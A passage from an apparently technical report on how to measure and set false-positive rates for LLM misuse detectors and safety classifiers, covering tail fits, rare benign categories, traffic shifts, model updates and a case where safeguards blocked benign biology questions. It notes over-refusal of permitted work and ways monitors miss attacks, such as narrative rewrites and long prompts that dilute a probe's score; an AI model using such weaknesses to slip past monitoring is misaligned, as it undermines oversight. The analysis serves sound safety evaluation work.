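The comparison also favours the margins somewhat, because the umbrella method used only a fifth of the training data to set its thresholds. The data sets are also too small to confirm the very low error rates the method is meant to achieve. The corruption set has 428 protected cases, and the ten repetitions reuse them. By the rule of three, even zero errors in 428 independent cases would show only that the error rate was below about 0.7%.

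Gruffaz and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to mislabelled examples, since one wrong label can determine the highest score. It also assumes that each feature has a single peak. They say the conditions for their theorem are hard and sometimes impossible to verify, and they treat the theory mainly as motivation for the algorithm.

### Biometrics

Biometric testers have an unusually strong reason to extrapolate. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) cites systems with false-match rates of one in 100 million or lower. By the rule of 30, measuring a rate of one in 100 million takes 3 billion comparisons between different people, or every pair among about 77,000 people. Measuring a rate of one in a million takes 30 million comparisons, or every pair among about 7,700 people.

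Biometrics now has a standard for estimating such rates from smaller samples, ISO's *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024). It offers two methods, a GPD fit and a related model for the highest scores in each block of data. Evaluators must check the fit and report a confidence interval. If they calculate rates at several thresholds, ISO treats those with narrower intervals as more reliable. This is reasonable when the curve fits, but a badly chosen curve can also produce a narrow interval.

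Twins and siblings can produce a small second peak among the highest scores. According to ISO, the method still works in this case, and evaluators can analyse the groups separately if the peak is large enough to matter. However, the peak appears only if the sample includes enough related people, so a sample of unrelated volunteers gives little information about twins.

Schuckers (2012) discussed using extreme value theory to predict a system's performance on a database of 10 million people from results on a database of 1,000. Tulyakov (2011) disputed the assumption in earlier predictions that scores are independent draws from one distribution.

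Extrapolation can err in either direction when the curve is fitted to all the scores instead of only the tail. *Voice Biometrics Security* (2019) modelled speaker-recognition scores with a normal distribution, whose right tail was longer than that of the data. At a strict threshold, the model predicted a false-acceptance rate of 70% for the most similar of 100,000 voices, and a manual correction lowered the estimate to 54%. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) found the opposite error in a fingerprint system that used mixtures of logistic distributions. The real scores of non-matching prints had a longer right tail than the model, so the model significantly underestimated the risk of a false identification. Fitting only the tail reduces this kind of error but cannot rule it out beyond the observed scores.

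### What makes a fitted tail fail

The most serious problem for misuse detectors is a rare group of benign requests with very high scores, like twins in biometrics. A sample may miss the group, and if it contains only one or two of these requests, an analyst could easily dismiss them as outliers.

Another problem is slow convergence to the GPD limit. The log-normal distribution is a standard example, and a detector's odds follow it if the log-odds are normally distributed. The limiting shape parameter is zero, but when the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, the value that best describes the tail locally is about 0.25 at the top 1% and still 0.19 at the top 0.01%.

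An analyst who fixed the shape at zero and matched the mean exceedance of the top 1% would set the threshold for an FPR of 0.01% at odds of 33, where the true FPR is 0.023%. The correct threshold is 41. For a target of 0.001%, the true FPR would be about seven times the target. Using the local shape and scale at the top 1% gives a threshold of 43 and an FPR of 0.008%, much closer to the 0.01% target. But the analyst has to estimate that shape, and with 200 exceedances the estimate has a standard error of about 0.09.

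Repeated requests make the fit look more precise than it is. If the 200 exceedances in the earlier example were really 40 templates with five identical scores each, they would be only as informative as 40 exceedances. The FPR would then be uncertain by a factor of about 11, but a program that treated the copies as independent would still report a factor of 2.9.

### Checking the method on held-out requests

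A provider with a large benign set can test extrapolation directly. With a million benign requests, the check could work as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 requests at random, keeping all requests from one user or template together.
2. Fit a GPD to the top 1% of their scores and calculate the threshold for an FPR of 0.01%.
3. Count how many of the other 980,000 requests score above it. The expected number is 98.
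4. Repeat the process with 49 other subsamples, using the same rules for the fit each time.

The test needs many fits because, even if the GPD describes the tail perfectly, sampling error means that the threshold from a single fit could flag anywhere from about 33 to 290 of the held-out requests. Under the same assumption, the median count across 50 fits, each to an independent set of requests, should usually be within about 30% of 98. A median of 200 would be good evidence that the method sets thresholds too low for this detector.

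The provider should also compare the results with those of a simpler rule, such as setting the threshold at the second-highest score in each subsample. That rule has an expected FPR of 0.01% without any assumption about the tail, and its counts would mostly range from about 12 to 275. A well-fitting GPD has almost the same upper end, so at this sample size the fit helps mainly by producing fewer thresholds that are much too strict.

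With only 30,000 benign requests, a provider can run a smaller version of the test by fitting on 2,000 requests, predicting the threshold that would flag 0.1% of benign requests, and counting flags among the other 28,000. A count near the expected 28 supports the method at 0.1%, but the tail could still change shape before 0.01%.

### Whether to rely on extrapolation

The best argument for extrapolation is that providers sometimes have to choose a threshold before they have enough data. Setting the threshold at the highest of 5,000 benign scores gives only 39% confidence that the FPR is below 0.01%. Providers also retrain their detectors often, and checking 30,000 new benign requests each time may be impractical. A tail fit uses the distances between high scores, which a rule based only on ranks ignores, and it can provide an upper confidence limit. Fitting a normal curve, the common alternative,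 did much worse in simulations by Pugh and colleagues.

The argument against tail extrapolation is that it relies on an assumption about scores nobody has seen. That assumption is poorly suited to misuse detectors because their highest benign scores may come from a few unusual groups of users. Providers can also collect and check more data, whereas hydrologists can't quickly obtain another century of flood records.

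For a target false-positive rate of 0.01%, extrapolation is a sensible way to choose a first threshold, preferably from the upper confidence limit. But a provider that wants to claim the rate publicly should count flags on new benign requests. The case for extrapolation is stronger at 0.001%, where confirming the rate directly takes about 300,000 benign requests even if none are flagged, but the estimates are also much less certain.

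## Why do rare kinds of harmless request decide the rate?

A detector with an overall FPR of 0.01% can flag half of all toxicology questions and hardly anything else. When the overall rate is this low, a small group of requests that resemble misuse can produce most of the false flags, even if it makes up only a few hundredths of a percent of benign traffic. In published tests, detectors flag some kinds of harmless request far more often than others, but the published results don't include how common those kinds are.

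The overall FPR is a weighted average. If category *i* makes up a fraction *w*ᵢ of benign traffic (its category share) and the detector flags a fraction *f*ᵢ of the requests in it, then

*f* = Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, summed over all categories.

The figures in this example are invented, but they add up to the target rate.

| Category | Category share | Category FPR | Contribution to overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
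| Violent fiction | 0.02% | 20% | 0.004 points |
| Toxicology questions | 0.01% | 50% | 0.005 points |
| Everything else | 99.97% | 0.001% | 0.001 points |
| All benign requests | 100% | 0.010% | 0.010 points |

Toxicology questions and requests for violent fiction make up 0.03% of the traffic but account for nine tenths of the false flags. Out of 10 million benign requests a day, the detector flags 500 of the 1,000 toxicology questions, 400 of the 2,000 requests for violent fiction and about 100 of the rest.

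Removing every false flag outside the two rare groups would lower the overall FPR only from 0.010% to 0.009%, while cutting the rate on toxicology questions from 50% to 10% would lower it to 0.006%. The average is also a poor guide to any one user's rate. Someone who never asks about either subject has one request in 100,000 flagged, while a toxicologist has half of their toxicology questions flagged.

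### What a random sample contains

A random sample of 30,000 benign requests contains about six requests for violent fiction and three toxicology questions. It has a 5% chance of containing no toxicology questions. On average, the detector flags three requests in the sample: 1.5 toxicology questions, 1.2 fiction requests and 0.3 other requests.

The binomial calculations still hold for such a sample if the requests are independent and drawn from all benign traffic, because each request then has a 0.01% chance of being a false flag, however much the rate varies between categories. But much of the random variation in the number of false flags comes from how many toxicology questions the sample contains. The chance of seeing no false flags is 22% if the sample contains no toxicology questions, and about 0.3% if it contains six.

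Such a sample can't show which category is responsible. If it contains three toxicology questions and the detector flags two, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that category's FPR runs from 9% to 99%. Estimating a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 toxicology questions, and a random sample would need nearly a million requests to include that many. Deliberately oversampling the category takes far fewer requests.

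Benign test sets that don't come from random traffic carry a greater risk of understating the FPR. Suppose a provider assembles 30,000 prompts from everyday tasks and includes neither fiction nor toxicology. The detector's FPR on such prompts is 0.001%, so it has a 74% chance of flagging none of them. If it flags none, the provider would report an FPR below 0.01% with 95% confidence, although the rate on real traffic is exactly 0.01%. Careful labelling can cause the same error, because reviewers who discard requests they can't confidently call benign will discard toxicology questions more often than recipes.

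### Why a smooth tail can miss the group

The share of benign requests that score above a threshold *t* is Σ *w*ᵢ*S*ᵢ(*t*), where *w*ᵢ is category *i*'s share of all benign requests and *S*ᵢ(*t*) is the share of category *i* that scores above *t*. The largest categories make up most of this sum when *t* is moderate, but a tiny category with high scores can make up most of it when *t* is high.

The bell curves from the start of this report can reproduce the example if ordinary requests have an average score of 0, violent fiction 3.42 and toxicology questions 4.26, all with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful requests still average 5.

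| Threshold | Flags on ordinary requests | Flags on the two rare groups | Overall FPR | Rare groups' share of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 0.99% | 0.027% | 1.02% | 3% |
| 3.09 | 0.10% | 0.021% | 0.12% | 18% |
| 3.72 | 0.010% | 0.015% | 0.025% | 60% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 0.009% | 0.010% | 90% |
| 5.00 | 0.00003% | 0.0034% | 0.0035% | 99% |

*The two middle columns give flags as a percentage of all benign requests.*

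A curve that fitted the ordinary requests perfectly would put the threshold for an FPR of 0.01% at 3.72, where the true rate is two and a half times the target. For an FPR of 0.001%, it would put the threshold at 4.26, where the true rate is ten times the target.

Fitting the tail to all the scores, as extreme value theory recommends, helps somewhat. The two rare groups raise the mean exceedance above 2.33 from 0.34 to 0.37. An exponential tail with that mean would give a threshold of 4.05 for the 0.01% target and a true FPR of 0.014%. For the 0.001% target, the true FPR would still be about four times the target. Even this partial correction depends on only about eight requests from the rare groups, out of the 305 that score above 2.33 in a sample of 30,000.

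The rare groups also make the detector miss more misuse. They raise the threshold needed to meet the 0.01% target from 3.72 to 4.26, which reduces the share of harmful requests the detector catches from 90% to 77%.

A provider can look for this problem by reading the 20 or so benign requests with the highest scores. If most of them concern one subject, a curve fitted to most of the traffic will predict the tail poorly. If they are varied, that is only mildly reassuring, because the sample may have missed the rare kind of request that scores high.

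### Evidence from hard negatives

Hard negatives are benign requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones. In the Gemini tests, Kramár and colleagues used short cybersecurity requests that experts selected and labelled, such as questions about how a past breach happened or requests to check code for vulnerabilities. The multi-turn hard negatives in the table are the 61 or so attack-like conversations discussed earlier. The ordinary prompts in the test were all about coding.

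| Classifier | Ordinary prompts | Short hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 5.37% | 6.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% |

All 16 classifiers in the comparison flagged the short hard negatives about 5 to 54 times as often as the ordinary prompts. The individual rates are imprecise. The percentages suggest a set of about 149 short hard negatives. If so, the selected probe flagged ten of them, and the 95% interval for its rate is about 3% to 12%, still well above 0.7%.

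The team accepted this gap. It wanted almost no ordinary prompts flagged and considered occasional flags on hard negatives acceptable, so its loss function weights a false positive on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a hard negative. The validation data contained no hard negatives, so they did not affect the choice of threshold.

Whether hard negatives dominate the overall FPR depends on their share of traffic, which Kramár and colleagues do not report. They produce half of all false flags when their share is *f*₀/(*f*₀ + *f*₁), where *f*₀ is the FPR on ordinary requests and *f*₁ the FPR on hard negatives. That share is 9.4% for the selected probe and the short hard negatives, and 1.8% for the AlphaEvolve probe. In the example at the start of this section, toxicology questions would produce half of all false flags at 0.002% of traffic. If *f*₁ stays the same, lowering *f*₀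 lowers this share, so rarer groups can determine the overall FPR.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) made the comparison stricter by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject and in similar wording, such as deploying a piece of malware and analysing it after an incident. Schwarz trained simple probes for five open-weight language models on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate harmful set. On the main collection of 70 pairs, these probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the harmless requests.

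Probes that also account for how activations normally vary did better but still flagged many harmless requests. Schwarz fitted six of them using a larger reference collection. On the part of that collection used to set the thresholds, each probe flagged one of 479 harmless requests (0.2%), and it was the same request for all six. At the same thresholds, the probes flagged 9 to 18 of the 70 matched harmless requests (13% to 26%).

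These percentages describe difficult cases, and Schwarz notes that they don't estimate rates on natural traffic. Language models drafted the pairs, and no second person independently checked his labels. He also set the thresholds for a high detection rate, whereas a provider aiming for an FPR of 0.01% would set them much higher and flag fewer harmless requests, but would also catch fewer harmful ones. Three other types of probe in the study flagged at most 21% of the matched harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

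Better training data may help. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs and tested them on held-out pairs, the average of the two error rates fell to between 4% and 11%. The activations therefore contain much of the information needed to separate the requests, but probes trained on broad contrasts do not use it.

Two detectors can also have the same false-positive rate on general traffic but different rates on scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that setting, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. They don't report how large the difference was.

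One set of hard negatives also can't substitute for another, because a detector that passes harmless prompts containing alarming words can still flag harmless requests about dangerous subjects. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how not to "bomb" a school test. The guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) flags 4% of them. Schwarz's simple probes flagged at most three of the 250, but at the same thresholds they flagged most of his matched harmless requests.

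### Fiction and role-play

The evidence on fiction is weaker, because no published study appears to measure how often a misuse detector flags violent fiction in real traffic. But there is good evidence that harmful requests in fictional form are hard to recognise. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a small safety classifier, lists prompts with elaborate stories or role-play personas among the harmful requests the classifier missed. The selected probe in the Gemini tests missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as narratives, compared with 9% of short, direct ones. Developers who lower the threshold to catch more of these attacks will probably flag more harmless stories too.

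One test suggests that a role-play format can cause false flags even when the subject is innocuous. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested its detector on 1,000 benign prompts, including one that asks the model to act as a museum curator and plan an activity for schoolchildren. The detector flagged 1.6% of them, which the paper attributes to their similarity to old jailbreak prompts that the system retrieves for comparison. Three other detectors had false-positive rates of 0.1% (a single flag), 0.6% and 2.2% on the same prompts. None of the four rates is much evidence of how often detectors flag violent fiction.

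The measured FPR also depends on which requests are labelled harmless. *GLiGuard* questions a benchmark that labels a request for the personal data of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, as harmful. In the three-category example, relabelling a quarter of the flagged fiction requests as harmful would lower the overall FPR by about a tenth, with no change to the detector. Such disagreements hardly matter at an FPR of 1%, but at 0.01% the disputed requests may be a large part of the false positives.

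Fiction and toxicology are only two of many possible categories. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) generates training prompts of 18 types that look dangerous but are harmless, including historical discussion, satire, professional work and harmful themes explicitly framed as fiction. The method discards prompts that the target model did not verifiably answer. This filter is reasonable for training, but it would remove from a test set some of the requests most likely to cause false flags.

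### The biology block on Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is a case where false flags were concentrated in a few subjects by design. When it launched in June 2026, the model passed certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic made the safety margin wide enough to cover almost every biology query because it judged that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months.

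A small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how sharp the boundary was. The tester sent the model 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of them:

- all 15 in high-school biology
- 11 in virology
- 9 in college chemistry
- 8 in college medicine
- none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

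One blocked question concerned natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

The test is undated, comes from a pseudonymous source, and covers only one configuration, accessed through Anthropic's coding tool. But its main finding is credible, because it agrees with Anthropic's own account and the contrast between subjects is far too large to be chance. Some of the finer conclusions are weaker. The tester stresses that the safeguards blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but each subject had only 15 questions, and by a standard exact test a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The safeguards blocked none of the 60 questions in the other four subjects, but that is compatible with a block rate of up to 4.9%.

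The headline rate of 36% depends on the question mix, in which each of the eight subjects has equal weight. In the four biology, chemistry and medicine subjects, the safeguards blocked 72% of questions. If such questions made up 0.1% of benign traffic and the safeguards blocked the same proportion, they would add 0.072 percentage points to the overall FPR, about seven times the entire allowance of one in ten thousand. At a share of 1%, they would add 0.72 points. A very high block rate on biology questions is therefore compatible with Anthropic's launch figure of interventions in under 5% of sessions.

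Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks (switches to the less capable model) by about 85%. For the update, the company consulted internal and external experts and rewrote the rules that define permitted and forbidden content to spell out which benign uses are exempt. Users could now expect far fewer fallbacks when asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, so the company said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

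The 85% reduction is in interventions, not in the FPR, because interventions include blocks on harmful and dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and harmful applications). As a rough inference, if the new classifier blocks everything harmful or dual-use that the old one did, and the test traffic was the same, such requests made up at most 15% of the original fallbacks. At least 85% were requests that Anthropic was willing to allow once it had a more precise classifier.

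### When the block is deliberate

When the safeguards block a toxicology student's harmless question, the block counts towards the FPR. But under one of Anthropic's definitions, only flags outside the classifier's intended scope are false positives. Toxicology is inside that scope, so by that definition the classifier has worked correctly.

Anthropic faces the same difficulty in cybersecurity, where it sorts requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing. They allow many low-risk dual uses but still block a large fraction as a safety margin. They are not meant to block benign uses, such as debugging or analysing logs. Anthropic acknowledges that high-risk dual uses are part of security professionals' daily work, and that legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is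 doing the work and with what authorisation. Often neither can be determined from the text alone, which may be all a detector has.

The intended scope also varies between models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology questions that trigger a fallback on Fable 5 do not trigger one on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less dangerous in that field. If the provider's policy defines what counts as an error, blocking the same harmless question can therefore be correct on one model and an error on another.

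The subject of a user's message may not determine the request's category. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks also cover files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so material the user did not type can trigger a block. A provider that sorted requests by the latest message alone would put some biology flags under coding or general chat.

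The same help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, although a large fraction of dual-use biology queries fell back. This may be because Anthropic does not count deliberate blocks as false positives, or because it divides false flags by all benign traffic, of which biology may be a small part. The page gives neither the rate nor the denominator.

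The definition of "benign" can affect the reported FPR more than a substantial improvement in the detector. Suppose the provider in the three-category example blocks every toxicology question. If all harmless requests count as benign, the overall FPR rises from 0.010% to 0.015%. If toxicology no longer counts, the reported FPR falls to 0.005%, even though the provider now blocks twice as many toxicology questions.

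## How far does a measured rate hold when traffic changes?

A measured false-positive rate (FPR) applies to the benign traffic and language model version on which the provider measured it. An FPR of 0.01% can double if a new kind of benign request that the detector always flags makes up one in ten thousand benign requests. In published tests, thresholds reused on new traffic produced FPRs between about a third of the intended rate and six times that rate. Updating the language model or lengthening the prompts sometimes raised the FPR by a factor of 15 or more.

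### A new mix or new scores

Suppose category *i*'s share of benign traffic changes from *w*ᵢ to *w*′ᵢ, and its FPR from *f*ᵢ to *f*′ᵢ. The overall FPR then changes by

*f*′ − *f* = Σ (*w*′ᵢ − *w*ᵢ)*f*ᵢ + Σ *w*′ᵢ(*f*′ᵢ − *f*ᵢ).

The left-hand sum is the mix shift, which comes from changes in what people ask for while the detector treats each category of request as before. The right-hand sum is the score shift, which comes from changes in the scores within a category.

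In the three-category example, the detector flags half of all toxicology questions, which make up 0.01% of benign traffic. Suppose their share triples to 0.03%, perhaps because a large pharmacology course sets an exam. Their contribution to the overall FPR rises from 0.005 to 0.015 percentage points, which doubles the overall FPR from 0.010% to 0.020%. On 10 million benign requests a day, 2,000 extra toxicology questions produce 1,000 extra false flags, although 99.98% of the traffic is unchanged. A score shift could also double the overall FPR if it raised the rate on everything outside the two rare groups from 0.001% to 0.011%.

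Whether a shift in traffic counts as a change in the mix or a change in a category's FPR depends on how finely the provider divides its traffic. Suppose toxicology questions stay at 0.01% of traffic but move from antidotes to lethal doses. A provider that tracks toxicology as one category will see that category's FPR rise, while one that tracks antidotes and doses separately will see a change in the mix.

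A confidence interval describes how much the estimate would vary between samples from the same traffic, scored by the same system, so it accounts for neither kind of change. With 384 flags in 3.84 million benign requests, the 95% interval runs from 0.0090% to 0.0111%. After the toxicology questions triple, the true rate is 0.020%, far outside that interval. A larger original sample would only have narrowed the interval around the old rate.

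The mix of requests to chatbots changes quickly. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the share of messages seeking information grew from 14% to 24%, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. New features also change the mix. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that after the company released a new image generator in April 2026, multimedia requests grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The mix can change even within a fixed public data set such as WildChat, which developers often use to set thresholds. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that WildChat's topic shares changed substantially over time.

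Changes that matter for a very low FPR can be too small to see in the overall distribution of scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) warns that monitoring a single score may miss shifts confined to one category. In the toxicology example, the share of benign requests above any given score changes by at most 0.02 percentage points. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest such difference, would need more than 90 million scores from each period to detect a change that small.

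### How far the rate can move

Two general bounds limit how much a change in traffic can move the FPR if each request still gets the same score. Let *p*(*x*) be request *x*'s share of the old benign traffic and *q*(*x*) its share of the new benign traffic, and let *A* be the set of requests the detector flags. The old FPR is the sum of *p*(*x*) over *A*, and the new FPR is the sum of *q*(*x*) over *A*.

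The total variation distance *D* between the old and new traffic is the smallest share of the old traffic that one would have to replace to produce the new. It equals the sum of *q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) over all requests that have become more common. The FPR can change by at most *D*, because

*f*′ − *f* = Σ over *A* of (*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)) ≤ Σ over all *x* of max(*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*), 0) = *D*.

Swapping *p* and *q* shows that the rate can also fall by at most *D*. A change affecting one request in ten thousand, with *D* = 0.01%, can raise an FPR of 0.01% to 0.02%, but no higher. In the toxicology example, *D* is 0.02%, so the rate could be at most 0.03%. The actual rate is 0.02% because the detector flags only half of the added questions.

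This bound is of little use for real traffic, where *D* is far larger than the target FPR. *D* is at least as large as the change in any category's share. Writing's share of ChatGPT traffic fell from 36% to 24%, so *D* was at least 12%. By this bound alone, an FPR of 0.01% could have risen to more than 12%.

A provider also can't easily show that *D* is small. The usual method trains a classifier to tell old data from new. If its error rate is *e* on equal amounts of each, then *D* is at least 1 − 2*e*. If the classifier can't tell them apart, *D* may still be large, because a better classifier might succeed. *VX-One* (2026), which describes a system for triaging attacks on computer networks, reported lower bounds of 0.15 to 0.24 on the weekly distance. Even the smallest is 1,500 times the distance that could double an FPR of 0.01%.

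The other bound uses ratios. Suppose no request becomes more than *W* times as common, so that *q*(*x*) ≤ *Wp*(*x*) for every *x*. Adding this up over the flagged requests gives

*f*′ = Σ over *A* of *q*(*x*) ≤ *W* Σ over *A* of *p*(*x*) = *Wf*.

The new FPR is at most *W* times the old one, no matter how much of the traffic has changed. In the toxicology example, *W* is 3, so the rate can't exceed 0.03%. In the ChatGPT figures, information seeking became 1.7 times as common. If no kind of request had grown faster, an FPR of 0.01% could have risen to at most 0.017%.

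That condition is hard to check because it applies to every kind of request that the detector treats differently. Toxicology questions could triple within the "seeking information" category without visibly changing that category's share of traffic. *W* is also infinite if the new traffic contains anything that the old traffic lacked.

Combining the two bounds covers traffic that includes new kinds of request. For any *W* of at least 1, let ε be the total amount by which requests' new shares of traffic exceed *W* times their old shares, which is the sum of max(*q*(*x*) − *Wp*(*x*), 0). By the same reasoning, the new FPR is at most *Wf* + ε. If each familiar request's share at most doubles and entirely new kinds of request make up 0.005% of traffic, an FPR of 0.01% can rise to at most 0.025%.

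A provider can allow for such changes in advance. To claim an FPR below 0.01% even if some kinds of request double, it needs to show a rate below 0.005% on current traffic. That takes about 60,000 independent benign requests without a flag, twice as many as showing a rate below 0.01%. The claim still relies on a judgement that no kind of request will more than double.

### Thresholds carried over to new traffic

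Thresholds set on curated prompts have transferred badly to prompts from real users. *Beyond AUROC* tested five detectors on four small language models, setting thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, the MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target.

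Some of this could be chance, since only about ten of the 200 prompts scored above the threshold. By the paper's calculation, chance alone could plausibly raise the rate to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that. MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower rates than those set on Dolly, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number. MTK and one of the other detectors had also used different Dolly prompts as examples of benign text, which may have made Dolly prompts score unusually low.

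Thresholds set on larger samples of ToxicChat brought MTK's FPR on that data set to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but they also lowered detection. For a linear probe on one model, the original threshold flagged about 20% of benign ToxicChat prompts and gave an average detection rate of 95% across twelve families of attack. The new threshold lowered that detection rate to 71%. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but still imperfectly.

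Anthropic's classifiers moved in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds using WildChat and later reported refusal rates on production traffic.

| System | Threshold setting | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 0.1% refused on WildChat | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% refused on WildChat | 0.038% |
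| Two-stage cascade | Second stage alone flags 0.1% of WildChat; first stage flags most known attacks | 0.036% |
| Final system with activation probe | No WildChat target stated | 0.050% |

On production traffic, the two systems calibrated as a whole had refusal rates 27% and 62% below their WildChat target. The cascade's rate was lower partly because an exchange has to cross both thresholds to be refused. Its rate on WildChat would probably have been below 0.1% for the same reason.

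These figures are refusal rates, which include correct refusals of harmful requests, so the FPR could have changed by a quite different factor. If correct refusals made up 0.02 percentage points of the rate in both settings, the exchange classifier's FPR would have fallen from 0.08% to 0.018%, a factor of more than four instead of 2.6. The production rates still give a rough ceiling on the FPR, because false flags can't outnumber all flags.

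The paper's chart comparing all four systems uses refusal rates from the first week after deployment, while the main text bases the final system's 0.05% on the month-long shadow deployment. If each earlier system's figure comes from its own launch week, some of the differences between systems may reflect changes in traffic.

A lower rate than intended benefits users, but it also suggests that the thresholds were higher than a 0.1% target required, so the classifiers may have missed harmful exchanges they could have caught. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. WildChat has about a million conversations, and if Anthropic used them all, a rate of 0.1% would have a relative standard error of only about 3%.

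### When the language model changes

An activation probe's scores can shift even when what users ask stays the same, because its input comes from the language model it monitors. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on one version of a model, set the threshold for an FPR of 1%, then ran the same probes and threshold on the next version. They used the same benign test prompts for both versions, so the mix of prompts could not have changed.

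The FPR at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons, most of which were between a base model and the version trained to follow instructions. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Nine other comparisons were between successive instruction-following versions or stages of training. The FPR at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. The two groups of comparisons also differed in how the probe read the prompts, so the results don't show that later updates are safer in general.

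The AUROC, which measures how well scores rank harmful prompts above benign ones, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, so a provider that checked only the AUROC after an update would have missed large changes in the FPR and the detection rate. In the case with the largest rise in FPR, the detection rate also rose, from 40% to 79%, because the scores of benign and harmful prompts had moved up together. In the one case where the FPR fell sharply, to about a twentieth of its old value, the detection rate halved from 74% to 37%.

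Stricter thresholds are more sensitive to such shifts. The update that raised the FPR about fifteenfold at the 1% threshold raised it about fivefold at a 5% threshold. The bell curve for benign scores shows the same pattern. If every score rises by half a standard deviation, an FPR of 5% is multiplied by 2.5, one of 1% by 3.4, and one of 0.01% by 6.4.

The provider can correct this kind of score shift by running its stored benign prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold from their new scores. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, with no new labelling. For a target of 0.01%, the provider would still need the 30,000 or more benign requests that the original threshold required. The mix of stored prompts also stays the same, so the new threshold doesn't account for any change in what users ask.

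Retraining the detector creates the same problem. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) uses benign samples to convert each new version's scores to a scale where each value corresponds to a fixed FPR. On one held-out split, the relative error was 7.2% at an FPR of 0.01%. The method assumes that benign traffic is comparatively stable while attacks change quickly. A held-out split can't test that assumption, though it may be reasonable for some security products.

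Scores can also change when the same questions are worded differently. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious requests learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. If an application starts wrapping its users' chemistry questions in a template full of commands, such a probe may flag more of them, even though the subject and intent are unchanged.

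### Long prompts

The largest changes in the Gemini tests came from prompt length. Kramár and colleagues built long benign prompts from short coding queries, keeping the same kind of request but averaging more than 900,000 tokens per prompt. They used no long prompts to set the thresholds and, except in one case, none to train the probes.

| Probe | FPR, short prompts | FPR, long prompts | Long attacks missed |
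|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

Sampling error can't explain the worst results. A rate of 7.76% on 812 long prompts means 63 flags, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 10%.

A MultiMax probe has several scoring functions, called heads. It takes each head's highest score over all the tokens in the prompt and adds these maxima together. Every extra token gives each head another chance of a high score. In the simplest version, with one head and independent tokens, a chance *r* that any one token passes the threshold gives a prompt of *n* tokens an FPR of

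1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If *r* is one in 100 million, the FPR is 0.001% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 0.9% for one of 900,000. If the target is 0.01%, the same threshold gives an FPR of one-tenth the target on the short prompt and about 90 times the target on the long one.

Real tokens aren't independent, since neighbouring tokens share a subject and code in a file may repeat. The formula would give the rise from 0.3% to 7.76% if a long prompt had 27 times as many independent chances of a false positive as a short one. For the probe with 20 heads, the multiple is 153. If the short prompts averaged 1,000 tokens and all tokens were independent, the multiple would be more than 900.

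The attention probe has the opposite weakness. It takes a weighted average over all the tokens, so a brief harmful request has little effect on the score when hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens surround it. The same averaging reduces false positives, which explains the 0.0% FPR on long prompts.

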